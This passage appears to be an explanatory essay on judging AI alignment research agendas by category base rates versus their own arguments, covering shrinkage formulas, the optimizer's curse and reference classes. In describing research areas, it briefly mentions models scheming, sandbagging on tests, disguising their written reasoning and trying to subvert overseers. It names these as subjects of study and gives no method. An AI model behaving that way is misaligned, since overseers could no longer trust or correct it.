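# Base rates and category priors in judging AI alignment research agendas

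## What an alignment agenda is and what a category prior says about it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund it, and they usually have to choose projects years before anyone can tell whether the work helped. They can base the choice on how earlier research of the same kind turned out and on the argument for the particular proposal, but they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

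A foundation can fund one of three proposals. Two mathematicians want to build a theory of agents (systems that pursue goals) and prove what keeps an agent's goals fixed when it rewrites itself. A university group has a method for reading a language model's internal activity, which it hopes will show when the model is lying. A small non-profit wants to write new tests of how models behave when they get a chance to cheat. Each team could have results within two years, but none could show that it had made a very powerful AI system safer, because the systems the foundation worries about most may not exist by then.

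The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a grant programme with a group of partners. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. These criteria did not include how often earlier projects of the same type had worked.

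By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million, listed 21 research areas and marked some of them in advance. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, put a star on the areas it was especially eager to fund and a dagger on those where a proposal would have to clear a high bar. A new plan for aligning superintelligent systems therefore started at a disadvantage, while a test of whether misaligned AIs could subvert human oversight started ahead. The marks were not success rates, but they affected how a proposal was judged much as a success rate would. The foundation admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew.

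### What an agenda contains

For a funder's purposes, an alignment agenda is a research programme that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. It has a problem, a method and a stated route from the work to that goal. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, an index page on a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, uses the term more broadly, for any account of what people are working on or think others should work on.

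The problem is what could go wrong. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides it into how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to build systems that do not try. The method is what the researchers do, such as proving theorems, training models or writing tests. The route is the chain of steps from finished work to safer systems, which funders often call a theory of change. UK AISI had shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change with its staff before the final review.

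Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, uses the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. The problem it addresses is that a model might scheme or cheat, and the method is to have a person or another model read the written reasoning. The route is that the reader will spot bad intentions before they cause harm. That only works if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and if training does not teach the model to disguise it. Most of an agenda's risky assumptions are in the route, as they are here, so researchers can carry out the method well and still not solve the problem.

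An agenda is also bigger than a grant. The research group Arb Research, which publishes a yearly survey of the field, describes an agenda as spanning many papers and organisations. A shared method, a shared aim or a circle of collaborators may hold it together. Some agendas are tightly run, like the AI company Anthropic's work on the internal circuits of models, while others have no leader. So a funder who pays for one project is partly betting on work that other people will have to do.

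### The main categories

A category is a group of agendas that share a method. The most detailed recent count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links to papers and posts, most into some 70 agendas and the rest under the companies that produced them. Adding up its figures for the agendas in each category gives the following sizes.

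| Category | Agendas | Papers and posts | Largest agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and controlling models from outside | 25 | 222 | AI control (22) |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Sparse coding (44) |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Red-teaming (57) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Three agendas with 10 each |
| Systems of many agents | 6 | 62 | Aligning institutions and other processes around AI (13) |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | Supervising AIs that improve AIs (8) |
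| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | Brain-like AI (6) |

These numbers are rough. Some papers count under more than one agenda, and the reviewers, who say they specialize in almost none of it, spent about two hours on each entry. One reader reported that three papers listed under a single agenda had correct links but made-up titles. The table is good enough to distinguish a category of 200 papers from one of 20, but not to rank theory against multi-agent work. A proposal's category also depends partly on whose map is used, because other maps divide the field differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, divides it into risk assessment, development and control.

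Theory-first work tries to understand agents, learning or neural networks mathematically, without waiting for experiments on current models. Agent foundations, the best-known example, looks for exact definitions of things like agency and optimisation. It aims to use them to prove what any aligned system must satisfy, and then to design systems that stay safe when they modify themselves. *Theory*, the part of the review's website that covers this category, also lists "heuristic explanations", an attempt to predict a network's rare and extreme behaviour from its structure. Where the review estimates the staff of a theory agenda, it gives ten people or fewer. Open Philanthropy gave the main reason to fund such work, which is that many current safety methods rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. Once that stops being true, people would need a principled account of the AI's behaviour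 to know how far to trust it.

Theory has also become a much smaller part of the field. For *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats racial harm, Silva (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of these papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025 because the total grew from 34 to 1,282, while the number on agent foundations went only from about six to about eight. The count leaves out workshop papers and forum posts, where a fair amount of theory appears.

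Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's mechanistic branch as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out which patterns in them represent which concepts. In sparse coding, they use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, so each has some chance of matching one recognisable concept. Reverse engineering is more ambitious and aims to recover the network's computation step by step. Other researchers don't attempt a full explanation and instead train a simple detector for one thing, such as deception. Interpretability and closely related work made up 35.7 percent of the papers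 in Silva's count, more than any other group.

Evaluations test a model's behaviour from the outside. Some measure capabilities, such as how long a task a model can finish alone or how much it knows about biological weapons. Others look for bad behaviour such as scheming or "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose to look less dangerous. Red-teaming means attacking a model to see what breaks. Testing does not align a model by itself. Developers and regulators can use the results to learn when they need stronger precautions, but someone then has to act on them.

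In the biggest category, researchers also work on models from the outside, but try to change or contain them. This includes the everyday training that makes commercial models behave, which Arb Research guesses employs the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. The route for that work depends on many hopeful assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to get than alignment and that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Researchers in AI control, which is in the same category, suppose nearly the opposite. They treat the model as already trying to subvert its overseers and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

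The remaining categories are smaller. Using AI to align AI includes debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Safety by construction aims to build systems with some guarantee, such as a program that provably meets a formal specification. Multi-agent work studies how AI systems interact with each other and with human institutions, since aligning each system separately may not determine how those interactions turn out.

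### Base rates, priors and the two views

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks and hands over a schedule. The homeowner can check whether the schedule allows enough time for the plumbing and whether the cupboards will arrive on time. Judging a case by its own details in this way is called taking the inside view. The homeowner can also call the builder's last twenty customers and find that five of them got their kitchens on time. This is taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out.

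The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the group of past cases the homeowner is comparing with. The base rate is the share that were finished on time, 25 percent. If the homeowner starts from 25 percent before opening the schedule, that number is the prior, the probability of success before considering the details of this case. A homeowner who then learns that every part is already in the builder's warehouse might reasonably raise the estimate to 50 percent.

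But the homeowner has to choose the reference class. Perhaps only three of the twenty kitchens were in old houses like this one, and all three were late. Those three are a closer match, but they give a much less reliable estimate than all twenty, and the homeowner can't tell from the data which group to use.

A category prior applies the same idea to research. It is the probability that a proposal will succeed, given only its category, such as theory, interpretability or evaluations. The homeowner knows what a finished kitchen looks like, but the foundation has no equally clear picture of a successful research proposal.

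### Three measures of success

Research can succeed in at least three senses. A project is completed if the researchers do the work they said they would. It is adopted if AI developers or other researchers use the result. It is decisive if it solves the part of alignment it was meant to solve.

A project can easily be complete without being decisive. For example, a project might aim to prove that a certain training method always yields an honest model, given unlimited data and computing power. The project is complete once it has a correct proof. It is decisive only if real training, with limited data and computing power, comes close enough to the conditions in the proof, which the proof itself may not establish.

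Sparse autoencoders are an example of an agenda that has been completed and adopted but has so far not been decisive. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers had used them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. The 44 sparse coding papers in the 2025 review suggest that other researchers took up the method. But the agenda's stated plan was to find deception and other misbehaviour among the features, and Barez and colleagues say it is not clear that current mechanistic approaches are enough for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

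A success rate therefore means little without a stated measure of success. Tests of model behaviour could plausibly do well on completion and adoption while theory does badly on both, and a funder would still not know which was more likely to be decisive.

### Three answers and where they part

One answer is for the funder to use the category's success rate as the prior and adjust it for the agenda's own merits only as far as the evidence for those merits is reliable. The funder might use a hierarchical prior, in which the estimate for a category with a limited record also draws on the record of research as a whole.

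Another approach is to judge the agenda by its own argument. On this view, the categories are too mixed and their records too short to be very informative, but a funder can check an agenda's assumptions one at a time, so a strong argument should outweigh a poor category average.

The last is to fund many different long shots and expect most of them to fail. This makes sense if a handful of projects account for most of the value, because choosing the projects most likely to succeed would then favour low-risk work with little at stake.

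The disagreement is over four questions. The first is which category an agenda belongs to, since a proposal that could be classed as either theory or interpretability would get a different base rate from each. The second is what success rates anyone knows, on any of the three measures. The third is whether experts can predict which research will work, because an inside view is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. The fourth is whether past rates still apply to a problem that nobody has solved, in a field that is changing quickly.

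## The case for starting from the category's success rate

When a funder reads a proposal and puts its chance of success at 70 percent, that figure is a measurement with some error. People who start from the category's success rate think this error is usually large in research funding, so they limit how far a proposal's own merits can move their estimate away from that rate.

### Karnofsky's argument about rough estimates

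The best-known version of this argument is about charities. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, made it in a 2011 GiveWell blog post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He was responding to donors who multiplied rough guesses together to estimate the good each charity did per dollar, then gave to the charity with the highest estimate. They admitted that the estimates were rough, but said that each was as likely to be too low as too high. He was also responding to people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction had to be the best choice, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success was enough.

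Karnofsky thought taking the figures literally was a mistake even if they were unbiased. Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews that average 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, but a diner who takes the averages literally has to pick the new one.

BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, had a formula for this problem. It added ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, to each beer's real reviews and averaged them all. A beer with one five-star review scored 3.78, a beer with ten scored 4.33 and a beer with a hundred scored 4.88. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

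Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The calculation sets the value of an average charity at 0 and measures the others in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far values spread around their average. Suppose someone estimates a charity's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best guess of the charity's true value is X/(X² + 1).

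An initial estimate of 1 leads to a final estimate of 0.5, an initial estimate of 2 leads to 0.4, and an initial estimate of 10 leads to about 0.1. Above 1, a higher initial estimate leads to a lower final estimate. Karnofsky was happy with this result because it means nobody can get money out of a donor just by promising a bigger benefit.

The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. In the comments on a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the error might grow only with the square root of X. In that case the best guess is X/(X + 1), which rises with the claim but stays below 1. Karnofsky replied that with a back-of-the-envelope estimate, the chance that the charity is really no better than average should stay the same however high the estimate is, which requires the error to grow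 in step with X. That assumption seems about right for a number someone made up on the spot, but less so for a proposal whose large claimed benefit comes mostly from the size of the problem, which may be fairly well understood.

The follow-up post also covers the case where several independent estimates agree. The final figure cannot exceed 0.5 with one estimate of this very rough kind, but it can reach 1 with four that all come to X. So a funder with poor information gains more from checking a proposal from another angle than from finding one that promises a larger benefit. A second reviewer who reads the same document and shares the first reviewer's assumptions would add much less than, for example, an outside group that tries to reproduce the early results.

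Karnofsky was much less sure about which average to start from. BeerAdvocate knew the mean score of its beers. A donor looking at a deworming charity could start from the average for deworming charities, health charities, all charities or some mixture, but nobody had the figure for any of them. BeerAdvocate also gave no reason for adding ten reviews rather than one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed the site had once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched. Karnofsky concluded in the essay's LessWrong version that a gut feeling drawn from many reference classes would often beat a formal prior that left out most of that information.

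### The shrinkage rule

All these examples follow one rule, which is easy to derive. Suppose the proposals in a category have true values that spread around the category mean with variance τ² (variance is the standard deviation squared). A funder's estimate of one proposal is its true value plus an error, and the errors average zero and have variance σ². The funder wants to blend the estimate with the category mean:

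adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × category mean

The blend can go wrong in two ways. It lets in a share w of the funder's error, and it throws away a share 1 − w of the real difference between this proposal and the average one. If the errors have nothing to do with the true values, the average squared mistake is w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ². Raising w makes the first part bigger and the second part smaller. The total is lowest when wσ² = (1 − w)τ², so

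w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Karnofsky's case has τ = 1, σ = X and a mean of 0, which gives X/(X² + 1) again. Exam designers have used the same rule since the 1940s to estimate a student's true ability from one test. Brennan and Lee (2022) give it as Kelley's formula in *Correcting for Bias*, where w is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students.

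For example, suppose a funder scores interpretability proposals out of 100. The average is 50, and the true values have a standard deviation of 10. If the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 20, then w, the weight on a proposal's own score, is 0.2, and the estimate for a proposal that scored 90 is 58. If better reviewing cuts the standard deviation of the errors to 10, w rises to 0.5 and the estimate for the same proposal is 70.

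The rule also depends on how much the proposals in a category differ. If theory agendas range from hopeless to excellent, τ² is large and a theory agenda's own merits should count for a lot, provided the funder can assess them. Someone who thinks the categories group very different proposals together can therefore accept the formula and still reach an estimate far from the category average.

The category mean has the same problem as the estimate, because it comes from a limited number of past cases. A funder can therefore apply the rule again one level up and pull each category's record towards the record of research as a whole:

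category prior = W × category's own rate + (1 − W) × overall rate

Here W = T² / (T² + s²/n), where T² is the true variance between categories, s² is the variance between cases within a category, and n is the number of past cases. This equals n / (n + k), where k = s²/T², so it has the same form as the beer formula, with k in place of the ten extra reviews.

A hierarchical prior falls between two extremes, and moves closer to a category's own record as cases add up. If the categories don't differ, T² is zero and every category gets the overall rate. A funder who pools the categories this way loses whatever the difference between theory and evaluations might have shown. If the categories differ so much that one category's record is no evidence about another's, W is 1 and each category's prior is its own success rate. A category with one success in one attempt would then get a prior of 100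 percent, and a new category would get no prior.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a funder has records of 32 finished agendas and a single measure of success. One of 12 theory agendas succeeded, as did 3 of 10 interpretability agendas and 6 of 10 evaluation agendas. Overall, 10 of the 32 succeeded, or 31 percent. The funder treats each category as if it had ten extra cases that succeeded at the overall rate.

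For theory, ten extra cases at a 31 percent success rate add about 3.1 successes. That makes 4.1 successes in 22 cases, so the prior is 19 percent.

| Category | Past record | Raw rate | Prior | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 of 12 | 8% | 19% | 41% | 70% |
| Interpretability | 3 of 10 | 30% | 31% | 57% | 82% |
| Evaluations | 6 of 10 | 60% | 46% | 72% | 89% |
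| A new category | None | None | 31% | 58% | 82% |

The last two columns account for the merits of the particular agenda. The ratio is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agenda will succeed than if it will fail. If the funder's reviewers endorse 60 percent of the agendas that go on to succeed and 20 percent of those that fail, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. To use it, the funder converts the prior to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. A 19 percent chance is odds of about 0.23 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.69 to 1, or a probability of 41 percent.

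If the reviewers endorsed successes and failures equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at the prior. The ratio has the same effect as w in the shrinkage rule, since unreliable evidence hardly moves the estimate. For a ratio of 10, the reviewers would have to endorse only 6 percent of the failures, and it is unclear whether reviewers of alignment research are anywhere near that accurate.

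In this example the category matters, but good evidence can outweigh it. The prior odds for an evaluation agenda are about 3.6 times those for a theory agenda, so a theory proposal needs evidence 3.6 times as strong to reach the same odds. If the funder had used the raw rates of 8 and 60 percent, which come from 22 past cases, a theory proposal would have needed evidence 16.5 times as strong.

The choice of ten extra cases strongly affects the answer. With two, the priors for theory and evaluations would be 12 and 55 percent, and with fifty they would be 27 and 36 percent. Choosing ten means assuming that categories' true success rates typically lie about 14 percentage points from the overall rate. That seems reasonable, but the funder can't really check it with only three categories.

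### Why the best-looking proposal is probably overrated

Funders usually compare many proposals and pick the ones that look best, which makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose three projects are equally good and the funder's estimates of them are independent, with errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 standard deviations too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for this overestimate, which rise to 1.03 for four projects and 1.54 for ten. With thirty projects, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

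The project the funder picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best project, and a true value no higher. The funder therefore overestimates the chosen project by at least as much as the truly best one. Since the average error on the truly best project is zero, the average overestimate of the chosen project is zero or more.

The funder's disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally good. When they differ, the funder picks the best one more often and the disappointment shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought, because their original simulation had an error. In their 2007 correction, with three projects spaced one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73 percent of the time and still overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

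If all 800 applications to UK AISI's first grant round had been equally good and the scores pure noise, the top 60 would have looked about 1.9 standard deviations better than they were. The applications surely differed in quality, so the true overestimate was smaller, but it is unlikely to have been zero.

A funder who overestimates the chosen proposals may still have chosen the right ones. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes the problem as a naive estimate that is too optimistic about what the choice will bring. The choice itself goes wrong when some proposals are harder to assess than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post on a forum for people interested in effective giving, simulates this. According to a summary of the post, two kinds of charitable programme had the same spread of true effects, but the errors in judging the speculative kind were four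 times as large. Someone who took the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

Categories of alignment research probably differ in the same way. A reviewer can run a proposed test of model behaviour on an existing model, but may have little evidence for judging a proposed theory of agency. If theory proposals are harder to judge, the most exciting proposal will be a theory proposal more often than it should be.

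Shrinkage corrects for this. Suppose a funder looks at every proposal that scored 90. Decent proposals are more common than excellent ones, so a few of these are excellent and many more are decent ones that the reviewers happened to overrate. The shrunk estimate is the average true value of the group, so it already allows for the lucky ones. For the three equal projects, τ² is zero, so every estimate shrinks to the mean and the disappointment disappears. In the simulation, w is 0.8 for the well-understood programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme has to look four times as good to get the same shrunk estimate.

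Smith and Winkler proved that picking the highest adjusted estimate leaves no expected disappointment if the prior is right. They also give a hierarchical version for people who are unsure of the mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that this version shrinks the estimates towards a mixture of a prior guess at the mean and the estimates' own average, and that some bias remains if the prior is wrong. Gelman and two colleagues, working independently on a similar problem, also used a hierarchical model in a 2007 paper.

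If reviewers overrate all interpretability proposals by the same amount, they can still rank them correctly against each other, and the curse within the category is weaker than the figures above suggest. But they will give too much money to interpretability as a whole. Comparing reviewers' scores within the category can't reveal this error, though a record of how the category's past agendas turned out might.

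Alex Berger, of the funder Coefficient Giving, commented on the 2026 post that the curse is an issue there too, and gave it as one reason for spreading money across several worldviews.

### Theory's record and a researcher's record

If categories have different success rates, theory is the obvious candidate for a low one. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued this in 2022 in a series of posts on practical AI safety research. They described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as mostly a kind of engineering in which people discover things by tinkering. Their main historical example was computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, with a lot of work on geometry and probability. Many very able people spent years on this, but the methods that eventually worked came from large datasets, computing power and neural networks.

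They also pointed out that new papers claim every year to explain why neural networks perform so well on data they haven't seen, and that the question is still open. They wrote that even doctoral students in machine learning theory would readily admit that the theory had not yet produced insights anyone could act on. They allowed for some exceptions, such as the finding that bigger models of the standard type reliably do better, but that finding came from observation rather than theory.

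Parts of this are now out of date. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that theory still plays little role in the field's daily practice and that most methods came from trial and error, but they list some uses for theory. Scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computing power, help developers decide how to spend a training budget. Other work lets developers tune settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of how networks learn is emerging, though as researchers in the area they may be inclined to think so.

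This record supports a low but nonzero success rate for theory when success means adoption. It is weaker evidence about whether a theory of alignment could be decisive, because most of the theory in the record was meant to explain or improve the training of networks, and a project on what keeps an agent's goals stable has a different aim. A funder can still put both in the same reference class, since both need mathematics to describe systems that have so far been hard to describe this way, but that is a judgement that the record can't confirm or rule out.

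Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that it is often unclear why a deep learning method works even after it has succeeded, so predicting success beforehand must be harder still. For projects with no results yet, they advised funders to reject anything plainly unrealistic and then defer to the researcher's track record, giving younger researchers some benefit of the doubt.

A researcher's track record adds a level to the hierarchical prior, between the category and the agenda. In the invented example, suppose a theory researcher has succeeded in three of four earlier projects, and the funder gives the theory prior of 19 percent the weight of ten cases. The researcher's prior is then 4.9 successes in 14 cases, or 35 percent. The four projects raise the estimate by 16 points, which makes up for more than half of theory's disadvantage against evaluations. A researcher with no record gets the 19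 percent for theory, which is a fairly mild way to treat newcomers.

### Whether anyone can supply the prior

All of this requires a prior, and in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst argues that for most philanthropic decisions nobody has one. The analyst spent two and a half years at GiveWell, mostly as the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. The article accepts that the curse is real and serious but rejects Bayesian adjustment as the solution, calling it a "wrong-way reduction". The term comes from the writer David Chapman and describes replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something even harder to get. Bayesian adjustment needs a record of what past projects were expected to achieve and what they did achieve, and that record is usually missing.

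The analyst grants that the method may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of such data. But most charitable programmes have never had a rigorous evaluation, and many of the causes in question are new. The essay criticises how people fill this gap. Some treat every outcome as equally likely, which turns ignorance into a precise-looking distribution. Others follow Karnofsky and use their intuition. The analyst thinks this is often sensible, but sees it as ordinary critical thinking that sounds more rigorous than it is when called Bayesian. Different people's hunches about an unlikely event can easily be 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.001 percent, and putting these into a formula leads to completely different decisions.

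Ben-Haim raises the same worry in his lecture notes. After presenting Smith and Winkler's solution, he asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. He then turns to a method that needs no probabilities, in which one sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still reach it.

GiveWell's practice gives the objection some support. According to the summary of *The best cause will disappoint you*, the organisation still makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, though it does discount estimates it finds shaky. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming by 0.13. GiveWell has measured programmes for years, and its co-founder wrote the best-known essay on the problem, so it seems better placed to apply the full formula than someone funding alignment research.

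Defenders of the prior can reply that a funder can't avoid having one. A funder who refuses to shrink an estimate has set w to 1, which assumes, almost certainly wrongly, that the estimate has no error. Karnofsky made a similar point about people who say their prior is too weak to matter. Even a vague sense of how past actions turned out tells a donor something, and it can count for a lot when the new estimate is very rough. Relying on instinct doesn't avoid the problem either, since a funder who picks the proposal that feels best is also choosing the highest of many noisy impressions.

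Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they seem to. Karnofsky also thought explicit formulas were rarely workable, and later recommended "cluster thinking", which means looking at a decision from several perspectives and not letting an uncertain one dominate. The essay's recommendations include using several models and funding work with observable results. A category's success rate could be one of those perspectives.

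For alignment, though, the objection undermines the numbers. The worked example gives precise priors because its 32 outcomes are made up. A real funder with no such record has no basis for saying that theory starts at 19 percent, though it can still say which way to adjust and that harder-to-judge proposals need a bigger adjustment.

### Priors that are too narrow for extreme risks

The other main objection is that in Karnofsky's examples, almost no evidence could outweigh the prior. In one chart, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10 with an error of 1. The formula averages the two and gives 5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments on the LessWrong version that the prior and the evidence couldn't both be right. Under that prior, a value near 10 is roughly 5 × 10²¹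 times less likely than one near 0, so someone who sees strong evidence for such a value should suspect that the prior is wrong and stop averaging. Another commenter thought the charts were only meant to show how the adjustment works.

In a comment on GiveWell's follow-up post, the researcher Carl Shulman showed what such a prior would mean for real charities. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich ones. If the value of charities followed a bell curve, only one charity in hundreds of billions would be seven standard deviations above the average. No evidence could then convince a donor that smallpox vaccination had done far more good than a typical programme, because a hoax would always be a more likely explanation.

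Shulman also used the example of asteroids. Astronomers spent a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades to find and check 90 percent of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. If humanity has a long future, that work was extraordinarily good value. A prior that rules out such value therefore implies that humanity has no long future, which seems an odd conclusion to draw from a view about charities.

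Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a bell curve for lives saved. He said the charts illustrated the idea, and that a log-normal curve, which allows for much larger values, would lead to broadly similar conclusions. Ord thought that even this curve made successes like smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution too unlikely. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where there was already some information about the spread, but not for work on extinction risks. Beckstead's view seems the fairest, because a prior taken from one kind of work can be much too narrow for another.

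The objection is weaker against a prior on an agenda's chance of success. The good a charity does has no obvious upper limit, so estimates of it can depend heavily on the shape of the distribution far from the average. A probability can't go above 100 percent, and a prior of 19 percent leaves plenty of room for evidence to change it. Short records also can't justify extreme pessimism. If all 12 theory agendas in the invented example had failed, the same method would still have given theory a prior of about 13 percent.

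That reassurance depends on some agendas having succeeded somewhere. If the funder counts only decisive results and no alignment agenda in any category has had one, the overall rate is zero too, and the formula gives every category zero. The funder then has to borrow a rate from other fields of research, and the choice of field could change the prior by a factor of a hundred. A funder who starts at one in 10,000 will still be at only about one in 1,000 after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Whether an agenda with those odds deserves money depends on how much its success would be worth. It could still deserve funding if returns are heavy-tailed, with a few projects producing most of the value.

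## The case for judging each agenda by its own argument

A funder who gives every theory agenda a one in 10,000 chance of success will reject nearly all of them, however good the proposals are. Some people think this is a mistake. They accept that past records can be informative, but think a funder who has read a proposal closely often knows enough to set aside the category's record.

### When the details make the category irrelevant

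A category's record is evidence about a new agenda only if the new agenda shares whatever made the earlier ones succeed or fail. If a funder knows why earlier theory agendas failed, and a new proposal lacks that flaw, those failures provide very little evidence about it. Statisticians say that the cause "screens off" the category, meaning that once you know the cause, the category adds no information.

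In the invented record used earlier, one of 12 theory agendas succeeded and the prior for theory came to 19 percent. Suppose that nine of the 11 failures occurred because the researchers proved results about agents with unlimited computing power, which no real system came close to having. The new proposal assumes a realistic amount of computing power, as did the other three agendas, including the one that succeeded. The relevant record is then one success in three. With the same ten extra cases added, the prior is 32 percent, about the same as for interpretability.

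The diagnosis is the weak point, because it is easy to find a reason for a failure afterwards, and whoever writes the next proposal has a motive to find one that doesn't apply to their own agenda. If the funder thinks the diagnosis is only 50 percent likely to be right, the estimate drops to about 25 percent. The funder could test the diagnosis by checking whether agendas without the flaw do better in cases that weren't used to identify it, but three cases are far too few for that.

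John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, gives a diagnosis of this kind in *The Plan* (2021). Wentworth attributed slow progress on the subject, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly to MIRI having asked slightly the wrong questions. Its researchers wanted to design an AI with certain guarantees, so they studied agents that prove theorems about their successors. Wentworth wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria, cats and markets. To study agents that copy themselves, Wentworth would start from evolution, where researchers can check a theory against what organisms do.

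If Wentworth is right, MIRI's slow progress is only weak evidence against Wentworth's agenda. But MIRI may have progressed slowly for other reasons. For example, a general theory of agents may be out of anyone's reach. MIRI's researchers presumably also thought they were asking the right questions.

### Where the outside view works

The best evidence for the outside view comes from experiments on everyday plans, some of which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only said when they would finish, and expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days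 before the deadline but finished one day before. They had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so they would have predicted better from their record than from their plans.

Yudkowsky accepts these results, but thinks they depend on the cases being alike. A student's earlier essays help predict the next one because it is as similar to them as they are to each other. People who forecast the effects of self-improving AI have no such set of similar cases. The economist Robin Hanson compared self-improving AI to the arrival of farming and industry, while another writer compared it to prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly all failed. Yudkowsky could have picked the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis", since each person picks the comparison that suits them and none of the comparisons is close.

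Two theoretical alignment agendas probably have more in common than farming and AI do, but less than two essays by the same student do.

Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views rely on surface features that have proved useful before, whereas inside views use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference, so people should ask how well grounded the concepts are. A funder can apply this test to a proposal. An argument that depends on five untested claims about "agency" deserves less trust than one based on two measured properties of language models.

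In an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), one character suggests trusting detailed calculation only where it has succeeded before. Under that rule, engineers can trust their models of a bridge, but alignment researchers would have to use the outside view, and they have hardly any finished cases to base that on either.

People also use "outside view" for things that have nothing to do with base rates. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives examples such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved an actual reference class, and complained that the rest gained credibility by association with reference classes. He wanted to keep using reference classes but drop the term. A critic of the essay thought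 dropping it went too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words, and suggested asking speakers what they mean.

When an adviser says that theory looks bad "on the outside view", funders should probably ask whether the adviser has counted past agendas or just finds the mathematics strange. Only a count can supply the category rate that the shrinkage formula requires.

### The record of detailed reasoning in science

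Scientists have sometimes reached the right answer mostly by thinking about how things work, and Einstein is the standard example. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (2021) argues that Einstein picked the right theory from millions of possible formulations after checking a couple of numbers. He must have ruled out most of the alternatives before those checks, so luck is a poor explanation. If such reasoning works in physics, it might work in alignment, and a funder should take a good argument for an agenda seriously even when its category has done badly.

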